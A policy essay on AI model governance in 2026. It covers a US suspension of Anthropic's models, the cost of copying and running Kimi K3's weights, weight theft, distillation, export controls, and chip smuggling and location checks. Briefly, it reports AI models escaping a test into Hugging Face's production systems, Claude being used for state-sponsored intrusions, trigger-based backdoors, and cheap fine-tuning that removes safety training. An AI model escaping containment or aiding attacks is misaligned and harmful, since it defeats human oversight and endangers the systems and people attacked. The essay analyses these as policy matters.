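Critics of the June order say it hurt the people it was meant to protect. CEPA argues that it deprived cyber defenders of useful tools and angered Europeans. Losing those tools also weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The size of the harm is harder to judge. Defenders still had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, and Mythos 5's American partners waited only two weeks. If those other models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could, as Anthropic said, they could help defenders as well as attackers. Critics can't easily claim both that Fable 5 gave attackers almost nothing new and that losing it seriously hurt defenders. Their case is stronger for Mythos 5, because only selected organisations had it. Switching it off took an advanced tool from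 those defenders but not from ordinary attackers, who never had access. The shutdown might still have protected against theft or misuse by a partner, the risk Lutnick called diversion.

Publishing the criteria would not have prevented all of this harm, because much of it came from how broad and sudden the order was. But a developer that knew the criteria could test a model against them before release, and would know what to fix if the government stopped it. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. He also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols and standards for releases, but did not elaborate. Another developer could learn very little from this about how to avoid a similar order.

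Officials can reasonably object that publishing exact tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the export control list, so every developer would know which models worry the government.

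Allies have to decide how far to rely on American models without this information. A British bank cannot tell whether the June order was a rare emergency measure or the start of a normal practice, so it may pay for a second supplier that it would not otherwise need. CEPA considers such doubts about the United States and its companies justified. Restoring a model after nineteen days doesn't remove these doubts, because the government can still issue the same kind of order without notice.

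## Model weights and what copying changes

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer or government can do that to weights on someone else's disks. Still, a copy is useful only to an owner who can run it, and it gradually becomes less useful as newer models come out.

### What it costs to copy and run Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights takes up four bits, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). A byte is eight bits, so together they take up:

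2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, can move about 1.4 terabytes in 19 minutes. The Kimi K3 download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and fits on one two-terabyte disk.

Running the model takes much more. K3 reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. This reduces the amount of arithmetic, but the next token may need different weights, so all 2.8 trillion normally have to stay in the chips' memory. Even in the four-bit format, K3 needs more than twice the memory of the Malaysian hospital's eight H100s.

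The simplest setup that can run Kimi K3 is eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models. Moonshot recommends 64 or more connected chips, because a large group serves many users more efficiently. The cloud company Spheron (2026) advertised eight B300s at $53.92 an hour in November, and 32 H100s, which can also run K3, at $70.40. These are spot prices, so the provider can take the machines back at short notice. At that rate, eight B300s would cost about $470,000 for a full year.

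Moonshot itself ran short of chips. Demand rose so fast in the first 48 hours that the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

### Open release, delivery to a host, theft and distillation

Weights, or some of the abilities they produce, reach other organisations in four main ways.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the developer can take back |
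|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights | Nothing that users have already downloaded |
| Licensed delivery to a host | The weights, under a contract | The right to use them, and the copy if the host deletes it |
| Theft | The weights | Nothing, unless investigators find every copy |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Future access, but not saved answers or the new model |

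Delivering weights to a host works well when the host has a business to protect. A large cloud company that kept a model after its contract ended would face a lawsuit and lose access to future models. Hosts can also keep weights on protected hardware, which makes the weights harder to copy. Smaller recipients are riskier. In January 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral confirmed the leak, but by then anyone could download the file.

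The usual yardstick for theft is still *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' top-priority operations.

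The report judged the fifth level out of reach at the time. One of the simpler defences is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows theft because the weights file is so large. At 10 megabits a second, 1.4 terabytes takes 13 days to copy out, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Attackers can respond by compressing the weights or using several routes at once.

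Recent evidence shows more about what attackers can do than about what they have stolen. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including some technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one AI-run attempt on a simulated company network at about £65, although no public model finished the attack. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, where many developers, including Moonshot, publish their weights.

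None of these cases shows that anyone took a leading developer's closed weights, but they suggest that skilled attempts are becoming cheap enough to repeat often. Defences that were adequate against criminal groups in 2024 may therefore no longer be adequate.

A company can distill a stronger model without stealing its weights, because it can collect the model's answers as an ordinary customer and train its own model on them. The answers are most useful for training when they include the stronger model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. The new model has its own weights, and it usually gains the stronger model's skills only on the kinds of question the company asked.

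In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Fable 5 was publicly available for about three days in June and fifteen in July before Moonshot launched K3. Training such a large model normally takes months, so answers from Fable 5 could have improved the last stage of training but can't account for most of K3's ability. Moonshot might also have used older Claude models, which were available for longer.

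Anthropic reported in October that other companies had tried to distil its models on an industrial scale, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from newer ones. Such measures make distillation harder but can't end it, because answers that are useful enough to sell can also be used for training. Moonshot has the same worry about its Kimi models. Databricks, an American company that hosts them, forbids its customers to use them to train a competing model.

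### The export control on closed weights

The United States adopted its first export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule required a licence to send certain closed weights to any other country. Applications faced a presumption of denial unless the recipient was headquartered in an allied country, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025).

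The control applied to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed would need more than nine months for that. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. A Japanese developer with a model above that threshold could have needed US government permission to send its own weights to a host in Brazil.

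Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exemptions:

- Published weights, which took most open-weight models out of the rule.
- Closed models that took fewer operations to train than the most heavily trained open-weight model.
- Closed models that a company built from published weights, if it added no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

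The exemption for weaker closed models made sense, since there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a better one. The exemption also meant that every larger open release would raise the threshold for everyone.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to ability. A common estimate puts training at six operations per active weight per token of training text. By that estimate, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while the highest figure developers had published by 2025 was about 40 trillion. Later stages of training add to the total, but K3 may well have fallen below the threshold. If so, the rule would not have covered even a closed model of K3's quality.

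In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria for the weights control, and it never enforced the control. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also removed the weights control and its extension to foreign models, as Holland & Knight notes.

This control therefore doesn't require a developer to get a licence before sending closed weights to a foreign data centre, although other export rules, such as those on military users, may still apply. The United States now restricts chips through general rules and models case by case, as with Fable 5.

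### Who can enforce an open-weight licence

K3's licence has two main conditions. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison points out that the licence for the previous version, K2, contained only the naming condition.

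Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. In practice, Moonshot therefore lets most users run K3 freely but expects its larger hosting competitors to negotiate. Seven hosts offered the model on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

Moonshot can try to enforce these terms against a company with a known name, money and a reputation, but it might not win in court. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them rather than a person. If copyright doesn't apply, Moonshot would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party. Most large hosts will probably sign anyway, because they want the next version.

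Licence terms restrain established companies but do very little to stop anyone else, including criminal groups, which are the greater danger. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

Only Moonshot can enforce its licence. A foreign government worried about misuse has no rights under it, and neither does a patient harmed by a badly adapted model. The licence barely affects the hospital if it runs K3 on its own chips for its own staff, but if it uses K3 through a large host, Moonshot has a say in whether that host may continue offering the model.

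### How much a kept copy weakens a threat

Suppose a user gets benefits worth 10 a year from hosted access to a model, and the upstream party threatens to end that access permanently from next year. The user values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the same benefits a year earlier. The threatened loss is then:

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 9 = 90

Now suppose the user also has a copy of the weights. In the first year the copy gives a share g of the benefit that hosted access would have given. In the second year it gives g², and so on, because the hosted model keeps improving and the copy doesn't. The copy's total value is 10 × 0.9g/(1 − 0.9g), which reduces the loss to:

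10 × [9 − 0.9g/(1 − 0.9g)]

| Share of relative value the copy keeps each year | Total loss if access ends | Loss in the first year, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | About 82 | 5 |
| 0.9 | About 47 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this illustrative calculation, a copy that loses half its relative value each year hardly changes the total loss. One that loses a tenth each year cuts the total loss by about half and the first year's loss by nine tenths, so an upstream state that wants a quick concession loses more of its leverage than the totals suggest. The downstream country in the river model lacks this protection because it can't keep using last year's water.

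The calculation assumes that the user has enough chips to run the copy, so control of chips can restore much of the leverage that copying removes. If the user can run the copy for only a quarter of its needs, a copy with g = 0.9 reduces the loss from 90 to about 79, instead of to 47. If the upstream party can also switch off the machines that run the copy, the loss goes back to 90.

Current American rules use only part of that leverage. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese-owned company can rent up to 757 H100s from a foreign data centre before the new licence requirement applies. K3 can run on 32 H100s, so the company could run 23 copies. That would serve a medium-sized company quite well, but not a service with millions of users.

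### How quickly a copy falls behind

The right value of g depends on the task. A model that drafts hospital letters well this year will still draft them well next year, so g could be close to 1. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its software is competing with attackers who have newer models, so its copy may lose value quickly.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. K3 fits that estimate fairly well. Its developer, Moonshot AI, admits K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but says it consistently beat the other models tested. On one set of difficult science questions, K3 scored 93.5%, against 92.6% for Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.3%. These are Moonshot AI's own comparisons, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets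 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also places K3 near the frontier, based on tests by the independent company Artificial Analysis.

A user can narrow the gap by downloading newer weights. Moonshot has since trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial exams. The new model is the same size, so a user could run it on the same chips.

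Smaller models are improving too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion weights that, by its developers' own figures, came close to Claude Sonnet 5 on one test of using software tools. At one byte per weight, this model would fit on the hospital's eight H100s. As long as developers keep publishing such models, the age of any one copy matters less than the gap between the best open and closed models.

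The gap was much wider in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of K3 that the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July 2026. Part of the test used 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

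In another exercise, the models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A user could reasonably conclude that K3 offers 60% of the benefit if partial progress counts (17 ÷ 28.5), or about 15% if only finishing does (one success against six or seven). K3 would therefore be much less useful to a government that wants a fallback for cyber defence than to a hospital that wants help writing letters.

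### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep foreign adversaries from communicating securely. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software. The government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000 under pressure from industry.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because US export controls were looser for books than for disks. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so, but the controls made ordinary customers less safe. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French student decrypted a message sent from one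 in about eight days.

The same thing could easily happen with published weights. If Washington tried to stop people from downloading K3, a careful hospital would probably comply and a criminal group would not. The comparison is weaker for closed weights. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can recreate K3's weights from a technical paper without a very large amount of computing power. The precedent is a good reason to doubt controls on published weights, but it is little help in judging controls on chips, because PGP ran on a home computer.

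### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

K3's release revived an argument in Washington that had begun a year earlier. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* lists other ideas that officials had discussed:

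- Adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Issuing an official warning about security risks.
- Allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.

After K3 appeared, officials also considered imposing sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national-security grounds, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, arguing that open models help innovation and cyber defence. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight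 developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

Both groups of companies had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models that compete with K3, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. The security question is still real, because a developer could train a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and users can't rule this out by testing. A government could reasonably keep such a model out of its own sensitive systems without forbidding everyone else to use it.

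The proposals would have worked through American hosts and customers, and would not have deleted any copies. The Entity List, for example, mainly restricts what people may send to a company, so it would not by itself stop anyone from downloading that company's weights. Financial sanctions would probably do more, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot and sanctions could make it illegal to sign one or pay for it. A Malaysian hospital that used K3 through an American cloud company could then lose access to it.

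The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a milder approach in which officials create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. This could work on banks and hospitals in the United States without a formal ban, but it would have little effect on the people who worry security officials most.

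Many reports attributed the popularity of Chinese models to their low price. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, that was true of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Some of K3's appeal must therefore come from its quality and from the chance to keep a copy.

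### Should developers publish the weights?

The safety argument against publishing model weights is that nobody can undo it. If a developer discovers after release that its model can help make a weapon, it can't fix the copies, see who is using them or close anyone's account. Users can also remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safety training. The British AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Even without such changes, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the July test.

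Gomes correctly replies that the same method worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose developer let customers train it further. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples and stop offering further training, and it can't do either once the weights are on someone else's machine.

One argument for publishing model weights is that it reduces dependence, since most countries have no other way to run a strong model on their own terms. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered AI chips. A state that can't train a leading model can still run published weights and adapt them to its own language and laws. The nineteen days without Fable 5 illustrate the benefit of having that option.

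Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips and AI tools that nobody can monitor for misuse. His evidence is strongest for chips, where American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that staff get around workplace bans, but it doesn't show that attackers would be just as dangerous without open weights.

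The two cases conflict most over how much a given release adds to what attackers can already do. The July test, in which K3 was well behind the closed models, is less reassuring than it seems. To measure the closed models' full ability, the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which most attackers can't do. Most attackers would be choosing between K3 with no effective safeguards and a closed model that refuses many requests and whose developer may report them. K3 could be the better tool for them even though it is the weaker model.

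The dependence argument is therefore convincing for models that add little to attackers' abilities, and for older models that defenders have had time to prepare for. It is much weaker for a model that leads the field in hacking or biology, because a hospital or ministry rarely needs those abilities and the whole world would bear the risk. A developer could serve both aims better by first offering a new model through hosted access, then publishing the weights after outsiders had tested the model and software makers had fixed the flaws it found. Moonshot published its weights eleven days after opening hosted access, and only four days after the British and American results came out.

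## Checking whether the terms are kept

An export licence that forbids resale does little if nobody can find out where the chips went. Likewise, a developer's promise to serve a particular model, or a host's promise to delete a copy of the weights, does little if nobody can check whether it was kept. In the table, a deployed method is in ordinary commercial use, a demonstrated one has worked in trials, and a proposed one exists only as a design.

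| What needs checking | Best evidence | Who has to trust whom | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | A signed reply that arrives quickly, or a physical count | The checker trusts the chipmaker's keys, or its own inspectors | Timed replies demonstrated and now in limited use; counts deployed |
| Who uses it | Account, payment and ownership records | The checker trusts the data centre's records | Deployed |
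| What it computes | Billing data, power use and network traffic | The checker trusts the data centre's measurements | Deployed where the data centre cooperates; tamper-resistant meters proposed |
| Whether someone copied the weights | Traffic logs, or hardware that never releases readable weights | The developer trusts the host, or the chipmaker | Partly deployed; nothing can prove that no copy exists |
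| Whether the supplier keeps its promises | Test questions, audits and signed hardware reports | The user trusts the supplier, an auditor or the chipmaker | Test questions demonstrated; hardware reports rare in hosted models |

### How much smuggling is there?

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

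Prosecutors brought the largest known cases. In 2026 they charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

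Other evidence has come out by accident or through the press. In October 2026 a report linked 32 B300 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, to state-owned China Telecom, because someone had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with military ties bought H200s the same month.

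Prices can also indicate how hard it is to evade the controls. A rack of B300s sold for about $2.8 million in China in October, against about $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. This suggests that Chinese buyers can get the chips, but not easily. If smuggling were cheap and safe, more sellers would compete and the Chinese price would fall towards the foreign one.

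Nobody has a reliable total for chip smuggling. Prosecutors see only the networks they catch, and some of their charges may fail in court. Nvidia's view is also limited. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told senators that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

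### Timing a signed reply

Suppose BIS wants to confirm that the Malaysian hospital's eight H100s are still in Kuala Lumpur. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer built in and should never leave the chip. A server at a known location in Singapore sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to make, and measures how long the reply took.

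Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip is at most this far from the server:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. A cautious checker would allow for radio links, which are about 50% faster than fibre, and set the limit at 1,500 km. That still rules out Hainan. The random number has to be new each time, or the hospital could record a reply and replay it later.

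A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. Because anyone can add delay but no signal can travel faster than light, the check can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far away. This prevents a smuggler from passing off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Malaysia, but it can also cast suspicion on an honest owner with a bad connection.

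The result also only places the chip within a circle on a map, which may cross a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even if a chip replied to a server there within 2 milliseconds, that would not show which country the chip was in. The time the chip takes to sign widens the circle. If someone extracted a chip's key, a computer near the server could sign in its place.

The method is fairly cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to monitor or control chips, cites a lower estimate of several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure is less than the Chinese price of five B300 racks. Researchers have demonstrated the method on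 H100s, using ordinary rented cloud servers.

However, a smuggler can keep the chips offline. A chip that never replies gives officials a reason to visit, but by then the shell company may have gone. Location checks therefore probably work best on companies that plan to stay in business and want to buy more chips.

### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses signal delay to estimate which country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Data-centre operators could choose whether to install it, and by default it didn't share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government.

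In November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies in South-East Asia that want to be its official partners, which gives them preferential access to chips. By 1 December it had extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) everywhere outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Operators therefore lose some control over who learns where their chips are.

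Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small share of the chips in use, since OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it hasn't said what will happen to a company that fails one.

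The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill has three main parts:

- The Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place for advanced AI chips.
- Chipmakers would have to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips.
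- The department would study further safeguards against theft, misuse and unauthorised transfers.

The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate's version had come from the Armed Services Committee. On 11 November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

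Leaders of both parties in the House have since supported adding chip restrictions to the final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

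Two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called the tracking requirements burdensome in July 2025 and asked for a technical review before any legislation. The bill allowed 180 days to comply, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. However, James Petrie, a computer-security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key, and IAPS thought the software could be ready in six months. Nvidia's own rollout has since made the objection look weak, at least for recent chips and cooperative operators.

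A stronger objection is that foreign buyers may not want chips that can report their location to Washington. For now, few have a good alternative, because Chinese chips are scarce outside China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that location checks only make sense if the US government wants to keep the chips out of China. Whether it does was less clear after it approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese buyers. The checks still matter for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import.

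### Counting chips by sample

Inspectors may still have to visit, if only to test whether the software's reports are true, but they can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company lists a large stock of chips and 5% of them are missing. Each randomly chosen entry has a 95% chance of matching a chip that is there, so the chance that 59 entries all match is 0.95^59, or about 5%. Checking 59 entries therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

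The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and, when the stock is large, hardly at all on its size. Fifty-nine checks work as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But 5% of a million is 50,000 chips, so inspectors who want to catch smaller thefts need larger samples.

| Share of chips missing | Missing from a stock of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
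|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips, and that the company can't move chips between sites once it knows which ones they want to see. The inspectors also need to confirm that each chip is the one on the list. A serial number on a sticker is poor evidence because smugglers relabel chips. A signed reply from the chip itself is better. Comparing a few hundred signed replies collected on site with what the location software reported would show quite reliably whether an operator was feeding the software false data.

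Inspections also depend on the buyer letting inspectors in. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit. Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit again, but in November 2026 it refused to say whether it had, according to Infobae. At the December hearing, Huang said Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections.

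Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November. A full count shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit, so it loses most of its value if the operator refuses the next visit. Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector, because it earned billions from Megaspeed. A government inspector would have fewer reasons to overlook missing chips, although foreign inspectors need the host country's permission.

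Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use today. Its main weakness is that it takes a lot of staff and cannot run continuously.

### Who rents the chips, and what they run

A chip can stay in Kuala Lumpur while its user logs in from Shenzhen, and neither a location check nor a chip count would reveal this. Most of the evidence about users comes from know-your-customer checks, and the data centre holds it. A regulator or chipmaker abroad has to trust those records or send an auditor to read them.

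Vague rules are harder to audit. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies, only by word of mouth, to keep Chinese customers to less than half of their business. It hasn't published or confirmed the limit. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, and Infobae as a share of computing capacity. A company that rents 40% of its chips to Chinese customers at high prices, and earns 55% of its revenue from them, would meet the capacity limit but exceed the revenue limit.

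The billing records and technical measurements that Heim and colleagues recommend can help separate training from inference, but they can't show which data a customer trained on. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong, because most jobs in a data centre are not large training runs. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs in a month, and 100 of them train large models. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. Only about one flag in six is correct, so somebody has to investigate the rest.

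The test also involved customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically measured how well the software works when a customer disguises a training run as something else. The recommender exception in the November 2026 rule requires an even finer distinction, because training a recommender system and training a language model are both AI training.

Power meters can't easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

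Engineers have proposed stronger methods for treaties between states that do not trust each other. A meter inside each chip could count its operations. H100s already have such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop. It would take another four years for enough chips to contain one.

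Another proposal would let inspectors replay parts of a training run. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the training data. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for each, and check that it led from one saved copy to the next. This could confirm that a declared run happened as the developer described it. To rule out a secret run, inspectors would also have to account for the use of all the chips over time.

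### Why nobody can prove that weights were never copied

Inspectors can detect missing chips by counting them, for example when a data centre that should hold 10,000 holds 9,500. But if an employee copies a model's weights, the original file is unchanged, so inspectors could examine every disk on the premises and find nothing missing.

Sampling does not help find copies of the weights either, because nobody has a list of every disk that might hold one. The 59 checks work because inspectors can draw from the company's complete list of its chips. Even on a disk they can search, inspectors may miss the weights, because an encrypted file looks like random data.

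Traffic logs provide partial evidence. If the host kept them honestly, they can show that no transfer of 1.4 terabytes left over a monitored line, but they wouldn't record someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

Proving that a copy exists is easier than proving that none does. A developer can train its model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then ask those questions of a service it suspects of running a copy. Researchers have demonstrated this, although further training can sometimes remove the odd answers. The developer cannot run this test if the thief uses the model only in private.

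A clause requiring a host to delete the weights when a contract ends has the same weakness. The host can show that it deleted one copy, but not that it had no others. A developer that doesn't trust the host therefore has good reason to ensure the host never has a readable copy.

### Running weights that the host cannot read

Confidential computing, the sealed-off processing that some cloud companies already sell, makes this possible. It relies on remote attestation, a signed report by which hardware proves what it is and what software it is running. Suppose a developer lets the Malaysian hospital run its closed weights on the hospital's own server:

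1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. When the server starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program in the sealed part. Changing the program would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and a new random number from the developer.
4. The developer checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches a program it has approved. It then sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the sealed part can read it.
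5. The hospital checks the same kind of report before it sends patients' data into the sealed part, also in encrypted form.

The hospital can then run weights it can't read, and the developer can't read the patients' data. Both protections depend on what the approved program does. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so the hospital needs to inspect the code or have someone it trusts do so. Otherwise the program could quietly send the data to the developer.

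Both sides also have to trust the companies that made the chips and built the keys into them. The developer can still cut the hospital off, because the server may need the developer's key every time it restarts.

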